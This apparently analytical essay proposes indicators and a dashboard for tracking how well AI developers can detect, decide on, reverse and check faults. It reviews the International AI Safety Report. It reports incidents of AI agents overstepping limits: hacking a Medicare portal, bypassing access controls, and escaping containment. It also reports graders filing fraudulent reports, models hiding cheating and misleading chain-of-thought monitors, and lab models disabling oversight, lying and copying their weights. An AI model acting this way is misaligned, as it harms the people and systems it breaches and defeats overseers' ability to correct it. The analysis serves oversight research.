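Paying interest on stakes doesn't make the price of a contract on human extinction informative. The contract is worth nothing to a buyer, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%, because the buyer could never spend the payout. Sellers never have to pay, so they will accept almost any price, and if their stakes earn interest, competition between them pushes the price towards zero. A low price on this market would therefore not be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

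Smaller disasters can push prices the other way. If the exchange would survive an AI-driven crash, someone who expects the crash to ruin them might pay more than the odds justify for a contract that pays out when it happens, just as people do for fire insurance.

One way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist returns $200 in nine years if humanity is still here. At 5% interest, the pessimist should accept if they put the chance of extinction by then above about 22%. The sceptic expects to be repaid, which would earn them 8% a year. But this is mostly a loan, and the pessimist may not save enough to repay it. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate also has no reason to take the bet, whatever they believe about AI.

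The more common remedy is a short-dated proxy, a question about an earlier event that should be related to the catastrophe. People who bet correctly on a failed shutdown in 2027 don't have to wait long to collect. But the proxy's probability isn't enough to work out the chance of catastrophe. If a market puts the failed shutdown at 3%, forecasters still need the chance of catastrophe with and without one, and no market can price those. Sceptics and concerned forecasters disagree widely about those chances, as they did over the METR question.

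Another kind of proxy pays out on future opinion, such as the median forecast in 2029 of the probability of extinction by 2100. Traders get their money within a few years, and new evidence about AI should move the price. But they are paid for predicting what other people will think. If everyone expects the median to stay at 5%, a trader who knows that the true probability is 30% can't profit from it without persuading the others by 2029.

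## Picking leading and lagging indicators

Oil refineries have a measurement problem much like the one in AI safety, because their worst accidents are too rare to show from year to year whether a site is getting safer. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP's injury rates had been improving, and a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower of flammable liquid will overflow.

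A lagging indicator, such as an injury rate, measures outcomes that have already happened. A leading indicator changes before the outcome does. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants and other hazardous sites from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, advises companies to choose one of each for every important safeguard. For an alarm that should sound before a storage tank overflows, the leading indicator might be the share of scheduled tests the alarm passed, and the lagging indicator might be the number of times the tank overflowed. If the alarm passes every test and the tank still overflows, the tests are probably checking the wrong thing, which a company tracking only one of the indicators wouldn't discover.

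The guide assumes that a company already has a safety management system and wants to check that it works. An AI developer may have no procedure for withdrawing a model, and if so, that is the first thing to record.

The US Chemical Safety Board responded to Texas City by asking the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to develop standard indicators with the United Steelworkers union (API, *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention*, 2012). According to API, all three unions on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009, which left mostly companies and their trade associations.

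The standard they produced, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the more serious leaks and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3, which API (2016) titled "Challenges to Safety Systems", includes events such as a relief valve opening because the pressure is too high. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management, for example overdue inspections. A Tier 3 event can be leading or lagging, depending on what you compare it with. The valve opens after the pressure has risen too high, but before the explosion that might have followed.

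Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting, while companies define their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for internal use. The public therefore sees how many leaks there were but not how many inspections are overdue. Anyone tracking AI developers has the same problem, because most of the leading indicators would have to come from inside the companies.

### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

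The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016) promises readers that a good set of indicators will serve as "your crystal ball". The institute's own Center for Chemical Process Safety is more careful. Its *Process Safety Metrics* workshop teaches companies to test each Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicator for its "leading value", which would be unnecessary if every plausible indicator had some.

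A refinery could run such a test by comparing overdue inspections in one quarter with leaks in the next. It might have enough small leaks for this but would have almost no major accidents, and an indicator that predicts small leaks may not predict explosions. BP's improving injury rates are a reason not to assume that small and large accidents rise and fall together.

This test would be even weaker for AI. At about two correction events a year, it would take five years to collect ten, and the models would have changed a lot by then. The case for a leading indicator of correctability therefore has to rest on a plausible mechanism. For instance, a developer that has practised a rollback should be able to complete a real one faster.

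### A pair of indicators for each step

The table gives one leading and one lagging indicator for each of the four steps of a correction.

| Step | Kind | Indicator and unit | Source | Updated | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Leading | Planted faults that the developer's monitoring catches within 48 hours (%) | Outside testers with access to its systems | Quarterly | Too high, because testers plant only faults they can imagine |
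| Detect | Lagging | Median time from a fault's start to the first record of it (days) | Incident reports | Quarterly | Too short, because it omits faults nobody has found |
| Decide | Leading | Deployed models with a published rule on who must withdraw them and when (%) | Developers' safety frameworks | Twice a year | Too favourable, because managers can ignore a rule |
| Decide | Lagging | Median time from first record to first action (days) | Incident reports, release notes, status pages | Quarterly | Too short if it omits faults nobody acted on |
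| Reverse | Leading | Time to complete an unannounced rollback drill (hours) | Independent auditor | Twice a year | Too short, because the model in a drill does not resist |
| Reverse | Lagging | Correction events still incomplete after 90 days (%) | List of correction events | Yearly | Too low, because people don't attempt corrections that look hopeless |
| Check | Leading | Known types of serious fault with a test that runs before every release (%) | Developers' reports on new models | Each major release | Too favourable, because the tests may be poor |
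| Check | Lagging | Faults recorded as "stopped" that return within 180 days (%) | Incident reports and outside retests | Yearly | Too low if people describe each fault narrowly |

All eight biases make mistakes look easier to correct than they are, so a bad reading is more believable than a good one. Readers should seek independent confirmation before relying on a good reading.

The first indicator needs outside testers because a developer's own monitoring can be unreliable. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. The AI model grading the task marked some of the responses as correct. In October, a different grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. If the developer measured detection by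 counting its graders' alerts, a bad grader would make its models look well behaved.

The delay before a decision can also look too short if the tracker counts only the faults that were fixed. Suppose a developer fixes two faults in three days each and ignores three others for a year. The median delay is three days among the fixed faults, but a year if the tracker includes the open faults at their current age.

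The leading indicator for checking comes from the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery. It is the easiest leading indicator to collect, since developers already publish many test results when they release a model. Rollback drills would be the most useful addition, because they measure what people would need in an emergency and take only a few hours. But a drill on a chatbot provides very little evidence about whether people could replace a system capable of resisting.

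### When more rollbacks are good news

If rollbacks double next year, developers may have become quicker to admit mistakes, or they may have released twice as many bad models. A list of all faults, corrected or not, provides a denominator that helps tell these apart, but each fault also needs a severity class. The two years of data below are invented.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults reported | 10 | 40 |
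| Minor faults corrected within 14 days | 9 (90%) | 34 (85%) |
| Severe faults reported | 10 | 10 |
| Severe faults corrected within 14 days | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) |
| All faults reported | 20 | 50 |
| All faults corrected within 14 days | 14 (70%) | 38 (76%) |
| Hours of use | 1 billion | 2 billion |

Developers got worse at correcting both minor and severe faults, even though the number of corrections nearly tripled, from 14 to 38, and the share of faults corrected rose from 70% to 76%. The overall share rose only because minor faults, which are easier to correct, went from half of the total to four fifths. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A dashboard that showed only the overall share would make it look as if developers had improved.

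The fall for severe faults is a difference of only one fault, though. With ten faults a year, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 22 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points could easily be chance. A dashboard should show "4 of 10" next to "40%" so readers can see how little data there is.

Hours of use are a better denominator for measuring how dangerous AI is to use. Severe faults fell from ten per billion hours to five, and severe faults that nobody corrected in time fell from five to three. By this measure 2028 was a safer year, even though a severe fault was slightly less likely to be corrected in time. Claims about second chances are about what happens after a mistake, so the right denominator for them is the number of faults.

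Neither denominator helps if the number of reported faults rose because people were looking harder, but the indicator based on planted faults can. Suppose monitoring caught 40% of planted faults in 2027 and 80% in 2028. If it catches real minor faults at the same rates, the 10 it found in 2027 imply about 25 in total, and the 40 it found in 2028 imply about 50. The true number would then have doubled, while the reported number quadrupled. However, real faults are probably harder to catch than planted ones.

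Differences in openness cause the same problem when comparing companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database of misbehaviour by AI agents, includes 21 incidents from the system cards that Anthropic published with three recent models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have disclosed more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The database also carries a warning that companies may have failed to report, or even to notice, much more severe incidents.

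### The Medicare breach and the missing months

Even a careful count can be wrong for months, because people often learn of an AI incident long after it happens. One of the best-documented delays began early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, with an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patients' records.

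OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported on 24 September, 97 days after the breach, that the prime minister had complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal it.

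OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A government inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no reporting duty and set no start date. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54, which depended on how closely OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

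Delays like these mean that a count of incidents by the date they happened keeps changing. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models, along with a voluntary reporting framework described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By 16 October, its disclosures page listed 19 incidents. Forlini reports that the four latest additions all dated from June, and that OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. An outsider's chart drawn on 1 October would have omitted all four, and OpenAI's own chart at the end of July would have omitted at least three.

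Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. OpenAI's agents may have behaved better since the summer, which is plausible because the company has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Or people may not have found the later incidents yet, a delay that nearly always makes recent months look better than they were.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with late reports of disease, and they use past delays to adjust for it. Suppose that 40% of AI incidents become public within three months and 80% within six. At the end of September, a tracker knows of eight incidents from March and four from June. The raw count has halved, but the estimates are 8 / 0.8 = 10 for March and 4 / 0.4 = 10 for June, so the estimated number of incidents did not fall. The adjustment becomes inaccurate if delays change. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning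 and evaluation traffic, which should reveal incidents sooner. If it does, estimates based on the old delays would be too high for recent months.

A dashboard should therefore label every figure with the date it was correct and keep the earlier versions. It should also compare periods at the same age, for example the 2027 count as known in March 2028 with the 2028 count as known in March 2029.

Forecasting questions need to allow for delays too. The conditional question for 2027 requires someone to confirm a severe incident by 31 January 2028. If confirmation took 97 days, as it did for Medicare, incidents after 26 October would not count. Moving the deadline to 30 April would fix this but delay the question's resolution by a few months.

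### Key risk indicators and their thresholds

The indicators so far measure how well people can correct a fault, but not how dangerous the next one might be. For that, risk managers use key risk indicators, which are measurable signals of how large a risk has become. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts established risk management methods to advanced AI, treats a model's capabilities as the most important of these. It also recommends watching for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

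Each key risk indicator needs a threshold precise enough to trigger action when the indicator reaches it. The framework pairs this with a threshold for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own to keep the remaining risk below the level the developer has decided to tolerate. Results from the planted faults and rollback drills in the table above could serve as control indicators.

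To set a threshold, the developer breaks a scenario into steps and gives each one a probability. Suppose the developer will tolerate a 0.1% chance per year that a model copies itself to outside computers and escapes the developer's control. The risk indicator is how often the model manages to copy itself in tests, and its threshold is 20%. The developer estimates a 5% chance that the model will try this outside a test during the year. Without safeguards, the annual risk at the threshold is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. To bring that down to 0.1%, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of escapes, which is the control threshold. If a later model succeeds in 50% of tests, the annual risk without safeguards is 2.5%, and the safeguards must stop at least 96% of escapes.

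These thresholds are only as reliable as the 5% figure, which is a guess about how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky might put the figure at 50%, and the safeguards would then have to stop 99% of escapes even at the first threshold. Writing the calculation down shows which number the two sides disagree about and how much more protection the higher one would require, though it doesn't settle who is right.

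Developers' published commitments can be much vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for matching its risk thresholds to containment measures, and 6% for its control indicators overall. The developer had promised "rigorous security protocols" once a model showed frontier capabilities, but did not define "rigorous". The developer did score each risk out of 64 before and after its safeguards, so it could have created a control threshold by setting a maximum for the score after safeguards.

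## How the International AI Safety Report tracks risk when evidence is scarce

A developer can set thresholds for its own models, but a government needs evidence about every developer's models. To help provide that evidence, governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned an international scientific report in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026 and covers what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it creates and how well people can manage them.

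The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave technical comments. The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed drafts, though the writers had the final say.

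The report's rules exclude policy recommendations, which presumably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same findings. The International AI Safety Report doesn't always follow this rule, since it states that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks".

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

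Waiting does more harm when people can repair less of the damage afterwards. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 million and would prevent an accident that otherwise has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. If people could cheaply repair 90% of the damage, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $5 million, less than the rule costs. If they could repair only 10%, the expected cost would be $45 million. Two governments that agree on the cost of the rule and the chance of an accident could therefore disagree about whether to wait because they have different estimates of how much damage people could repair.

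Several developers found a partial way round the dilemma in 2025 by acting before they had proof of danger. When their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, they released the models with extra safeguards. An if-then commitment is a more general version of this approach, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. This works only if tests can show when a model has reached that level, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now often detect when they are being tested.

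### Strong and weak evidence

The report treats some harms as established, such as criminals using cloned voices to impersonate executives and relatives and trick people into sending money, though there is little systematic data on how often this happens. Other findings are still emerging. In one study, clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI, but Bengio and colleagues caution that research on such effects is at an early stage. Evidence about future risks such as loss of control is weaker still, because it comes from modelling, laboratory experiments and theory.

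Sections of the report list what researchers don't know under a standard heading, "Evidence gaps". For loss of control, the gaps include how today's capabilities and tendencies will develop, and what level of risk should make safeguards mandatory. The fixed heading makes it easy to check in the next edition whether anyone has filled a gap.

The report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, which is useful because some important figures come only from those companies. For example, it estimates that about 490,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis. That is 0.07% of 700 million users, and both numbers come from OpenAI's research, which relies on data outsiders can't check.

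The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has stricter rules for describing uncertainty. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high, and combines the two into one of five levels of confidence. When it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

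Bengio and colleagues use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without giving them fixed meanings. Applying the IPCC's confidence levels to their findings would separate claims that deserve very different amounts of trust. The claim that nobody can recall an open-weight model would get very high confidence, because the evidence is robust and hardly anyone disputes it. Any particular estimate of the chance of losing control of AI would get low confidence, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. Low confidence would mean that the estimate could easily be too high or too low, not that the chance itself was low.

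A confidence level for AI would also need a date, because the AI models in a study may be obsolete by the time anyone reads it. Climate scientists, by contrast, have more than a century of temperature records.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The International AI Safety Report includes four scenarios for 2030 that its writers developed with the OECD. They range from progress stalling after 2025, with AI systems still needing a lot of human help, to AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive work. The report calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities, so they would be hard to score as forecasts. Models improved so much in 2026 that the stall scenario is already hard to defend.

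The report also includes numerical forecasts from a pilot study, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for AI forecasting experts and 8% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. AI reaching that level would be a good indicator of whether mistakes can still be corrected, because faster progress leaves less time to notice a mistake before a more capable model repeats it.

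### Monitoring and incident reports

After releasing a model, a developer can monitor its inputs, outputs, internal computations and chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). The developer can then filter dangerous answers, alert staff or shut the system down. Bengio and colleagues find that these methods prevent many accidental harms but are less reliable against deliberate attacks. They also warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor. A fall in alerts after such training may therefore mean that the model is misbehaving less or that it has become better at hiding misbehaviour.

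Bengio and colleagues are also not very optimistic about repairs after release. A few models support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect services in all three sectors, and fixing it can disrupt them too. A hospital, for example, may not be able to switch to an older model overnight. This is a reason to expect corrections to become slower as people rely more on AI, even if the technical part gets easier.

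Better incident reports would help show how often this happens. Companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, a law on transparency in advanced AI, also requires incident reporting. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said it was too early to judge the effects of either.

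One of the report's definitions of incident reporting covers cases where AI has caused direct or indirect harm, while the glossary's definition covers failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access with no reported damage, an incident that would meet only the second definition. The second is better for a tracker because near misses are probably more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

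### What would count as losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference matters here because people still have a second chance if regaining control is extremely costly but possible. The executive summary instead uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". That is easier to judge at the time, but people might find a path later.

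The risk depends on whether AI systems have the abilities to undermine control, whether they tend to use those abilities to do so, and whether people deploy the systems where they could. Deployment may be the easiest to track, because organisations can record their decisions about it. For example, a company could publish the number of its AI agents that can make payments or run code without a person's approval.

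The International AI Safety Report concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Much of the evidence came from laboratory tests. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Models that did such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

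In a speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that in recent months AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. For example, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July.

These incidents don't prove the February judgement wrong, since a break-out that a company can stop is not a permanent loss of control. But the International AI Safety Report had not specified in advance what would change that judgement, so readers have to decide how much these incidents should change it. A signpost such as "an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks an outside organisation" would have made the July incident much easier to interpret.

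### Turning a finding into an indicator

An indicator in the strict sense has a unit, a series of values over time and a threshold. Bengio and colleagues chart several quantities that have the first two, including these:

| Quantity | Unit | Period | Relevance to correctability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | Number of calculations | 2012–2025 | A rough guide to how capable the next models may be |
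| Length of software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time | Time a human professional would need | 2019–2025 | How much an agent can do before anyone checks its work |
| Attacks that get a model to follow hidden instructions within ten attempts | Percentage that succeed | May 2024–August 2025 | How easily outsiders can misdirect an agent |
| Capabilities of the best open-weight and closed models | Points on a combined index | Up to 2025 | How soon a similar model may exist that nobody can recall |

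None of these charts has a threshold for action. The rule against policy recommendations may be one reason, since such a threshold comes close to a recommendation. The report advises monitoring "concrete indicators" of AI progress, such as performance on real-world tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation, but it doesn't fully define them. The section on loss of control has no charts that show change over time. Its only chart of results compares two models on tasks that would help an AI system copy itself.

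The gap between open-weight and closed models is a good candidate for a complete indicator. The report's text puts leading closed models less than a year ahead, while the caption of its chart puts the gap at approximately one year. Those may be two ways of rounding the same estimate, but a precise definition would avoid the ambiguity. The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 tests into one score. The indicator could be:

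> When an open-weight model sets a new record for open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the *open-weight lag* is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as high.

Suppose a closed model first reaches 160 points on 1 June 2026, and the first open-weight model to do so follows on 1 March 2027. The lag is 273 days. Withdrawing a closed model might keep a new ability out of general circulation for roughly that long. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, withdrawing the closed one achieves much less.

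A reasonable threshold for the lag is 180 days. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, and a similar delay would use up more than half of that time before outsiders knew about the problem. If the lag fell below 180 days for two records in a row, the dashboard should show a warning that withdrawing a closed model may gain very little time.

The indicator has some weaknesses. An open-weight model could catch up with closed models in biology long before it does on the combined index. The count also starts when outsiders can first test a closed model, although its developer may have had the capability internally for months. If closed models gain one point a month, a two-point error in a score changes the measured lag by about two months, so a trend over several records is more reliable than a single value.

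The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous open-weight models are. Bengio and colleagues discuss assessing each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Small increases can accumulate even if each release looks acceptable on its own. If each of 20 releases raised the risk by 5%, the total risk would be about 2.7 times as high as at the start (1.05²⁰).

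Developers can partly protect a model before release by removing harmful material from its training data. This can be ten times as effective against later tampering as adding defences after training, but it may also remove useful abilities.

### Keeping up between editions

In the year between the two editions, the length of coding task that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under ten minutes to about half an hour. Annual reports were too slow to keep up, so Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates in between. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

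The need for updates has grown since then. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of these tasks was doubling about every seven months, which more than triples it in a year. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, task length would grow about as much between six-monthly reports as it did between annual reports at the earlier rate.

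The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel describes a version of the evidence dilemma in which the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act.

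The panel plans briefs on fast-moving subjects and another annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027. Its presentation of the preliminary report mentions trends but no set of indicators. The panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, would be a good first claim to track with indicators. Bengio gave a similar warning when the Safety Report came out, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Testing the claim would require measuring both safeguards and capabilities.

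The Safety Report's figures on attacks with hidden instructions show why a single measure isn't enough. The success rate was falling, though it remained fairly high. If, for example, it fell from 60% to 40% while each successful attack became twice as damaging because AI agents had access to more systems, the expected damage per attempted attack would rise by a third even though the safeguards had improved.

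### Objections to the report

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. The report's contributors included prominent sceptics of forecasts of AI catastrophe, with Kapoor as one of the writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser. One objection is that a reader can't tell whether the experts were evenly split or a few dissented from a large majority.

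The report does explain that the disagreement comes from different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it. Those are useful subjects for forecasting questions. Publishing the contributors' probabilities anonymously would be more useful still, because it would show how the contributors were divided and let later editions score the probabilities.

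Critics could also question Bengio's neutrality as chair, because he told the Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat". He has ultimate responsibility for the report, but the writers controlled its content jointly, and its disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent his views.

The 2026 edition's narrower scope is a bigger problem for studying corrections, because it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. The report's stated reasons are that the evidence dilemma is worst for newer risks and that the UN panel covers the broader ones. That is sensible for a report on emerging dangers, but people have tried many times to correct biased decisions and privacy breaches, so leaving them out removes some of the best evidence on how corrections work.

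A government that wants to delay could cite the International AI Safety Report's long lists of evidence gaps and its lack of recommendations. The report argues that a shared account of the evidence lets governments act according to their own values. That account could be more useful if it compared scenarios, as the IPCC does when it describes the probable effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming without prescribing policy. For example, it could describe what people could still correct if open-weight models were twelve months behind closed ones, and what they could correct if the lag were only three months.

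## Combining indicators into a dashboard

An open-weight lag of 200 days leaves plenty of time if developers usually find serious faults within a week, but very little if they take six months. A dashboard lets readers see both figures together.

### Which rows to show

The first four rows of the dashboard cover the four steps of a correction, because a failure at any step can leave a fault in place. Readers also need the number of serious faults, the record of attempted corrections and some measure of outside conditions, such as the open-weight lag. Eight rows is about as many as people can take in at once. Anyone who proposes another row should have to name a reading that would change what somebody does.

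Some rows need a second measure to balance them, because a developer could get a perfect score for speed by withdrawing its model after every complaint, even baseless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a new index of how well AI models refuse harmful requests. A model that refused everything would come first if the index counted only refusals, so the index also counts how many harmless requests each model answers. A correctability dashboard can similarly show disputed withdrawals, such as that of Fable 5, next to successful ones.

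Dashboard rows also become less informative over time. SecureBio, which runs a dashboard of biology tests for AI, watches for tests that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Similarly, if every developer passes a rollback drill in ten minutes, the drill should be replaced with a harder one.

### Whether to compute one score

Single scores are popular because people find them easier to read than a dozen separate trends. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes many such scores, accepts this but warns that users often misinterpret them. Two invented developers show how that can happen:

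| Developer | Detect | Decide | Reverse | Check | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. If each score is the chance that the developer completes that step after completing the earlier ones, the chance of completing all four is their product, which is about 7% for A and 24% for B. B would then complete corrections more than three times as often as A, although their averages are equal. Averaging lets A's good detection make up for its poor checking, even though a correction needs every step to succeed. The geometric mean ranks developers in the same order as the product.

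The minimum score is useful for finding the weakest step but is a poor way to rank developers. A developer with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.69 would rank below B, even though it completes 69% of its corrections.

A reasonable objection is that a fault can disappear without anyone checking. If the first three steps are enough to remove a fault, A removes 73% of faults (0.9³) and B removes only 34%, so A would be the better developer for its users. The stricter standard still seems right for questions about second chances, because a developer that doesn't know its fix failed has no reason to try again. Reporters had to tell xAI that its limits on Grok's images had failed.

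Averaging is fine when the numbers measure the same thing, such as three teams' estimates of how many planted faults a developer catches. It is also correct for rates across equally common kinds of fault. For example, if privacy and security faults are equally common, a developer that corrects 90% of the former and 50% of the latter corrects 70% overall. But averaging understates how well methods work together when each catches faults the others miss. If staff, users and outside testers each independently catch half of all faults, together they catch 87.5%, not the 50% that averaging gives.

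The United Nations faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the UN switched from the ordinary average to the geometric mean in 2010 so that the three would no longer count as perfect substitutes.

A correctability dashboard should show the four steps separately, without a headline score. If a newspaper or minister insists on one, the best choice is the product of the four steps' scores, with the weakest step named beside it. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a project that gives each area of risk its own index and also identifies a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on every count. A and B would both be on such a frontier, since each beats the other on at least one count.

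### What a weight does

Designers who do compute an average usually want to give some steps more weight, and their choice of weights can decide whether A or B ranks higher. A's average rises to 0.74, above B's, if reversing counts double, but falls to 0.58, below B's, if checking counts double instead.

The weights in an average determine how large a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another, though people tend to think of them as measures of importance. If reversing has twice the weight of checking, a developer can offset a 0.2 fall in its checking score by raising its reversing score by 0.1. Those weights are suitable only if the designer would accept that trade.

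Converting units into scores adds hidden weights. If a score of zero means a delay of 30 days, each day lowers the score by 0.033 points, but if zero means a delay of 365 days, each day lowers it by only 0.003.

Multiplying the scores avoids having to choose weights, but it requires the scores to be real probabilities, and 90% on a questionnaire about rollback plans does not mean a 90% chance of a successful rollback. A veto can help with this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a coding test in which work that fails any "blocking check" scores zero, whatever its other merits. Similarly, a developer that cannot withdraw its model should score zero for reversing mistakes, however good its paperwork is.

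### Developers that do not answer

A third developer, C, scores 0.8 on detecting, deciding and reversing but doesn't answer the question about checking. If the designer leaves the blank out of the average, C's average is 0.8. If C's honest answer would have been 0.2, including it would have lowered the average to 0.65, so C gains by not answering. Entering a zero for the blank removes that incentive but reports a failure that nobody has observed.

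Indicators often have missing data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a table of nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour for seven leading models, and most cells are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two tests. The report notes that the gaps don't necessarily mean neglect, because developers also run internal tests that they rarely disclose in a comparable form.

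It is best to print "no answer" and show the range of possible results. Developer C completes between 0% and 51% (0.8³) of its corrections. Anyone who has to rank the developers should use the lower end of the range. This penalizes a careful company that dislikes questionnaires, but the company can fix it by replying.

The dashboard should also distinguish "no answer" from "not asked" and "no cases yet". A developer that has had no serious faults has no repair time, so its entry should be "no cases yet" rather than zero. An open-weight model should be scored close to zero for reversing, rather than marked "not applicable".

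Even complete answers leave a lot of uncertainty, and multiplying the scores increases it. If each of B's scores could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, its 24% could be between 13% and 41%. The same errors would put A between 0% and 20%. Because these ranges overlap, the dashboard should not present B as definitely better.

### How often to update, and what a reading should trigger

The publisher should update each row about as often as there is something new to report. Daily updates suit a count with hundreds of cases a month, but not correction events, which happen a few times a year. Quarterly updates would suit most rows, and fixed dates would stop the publisher from delaying an update until the figure looks better.

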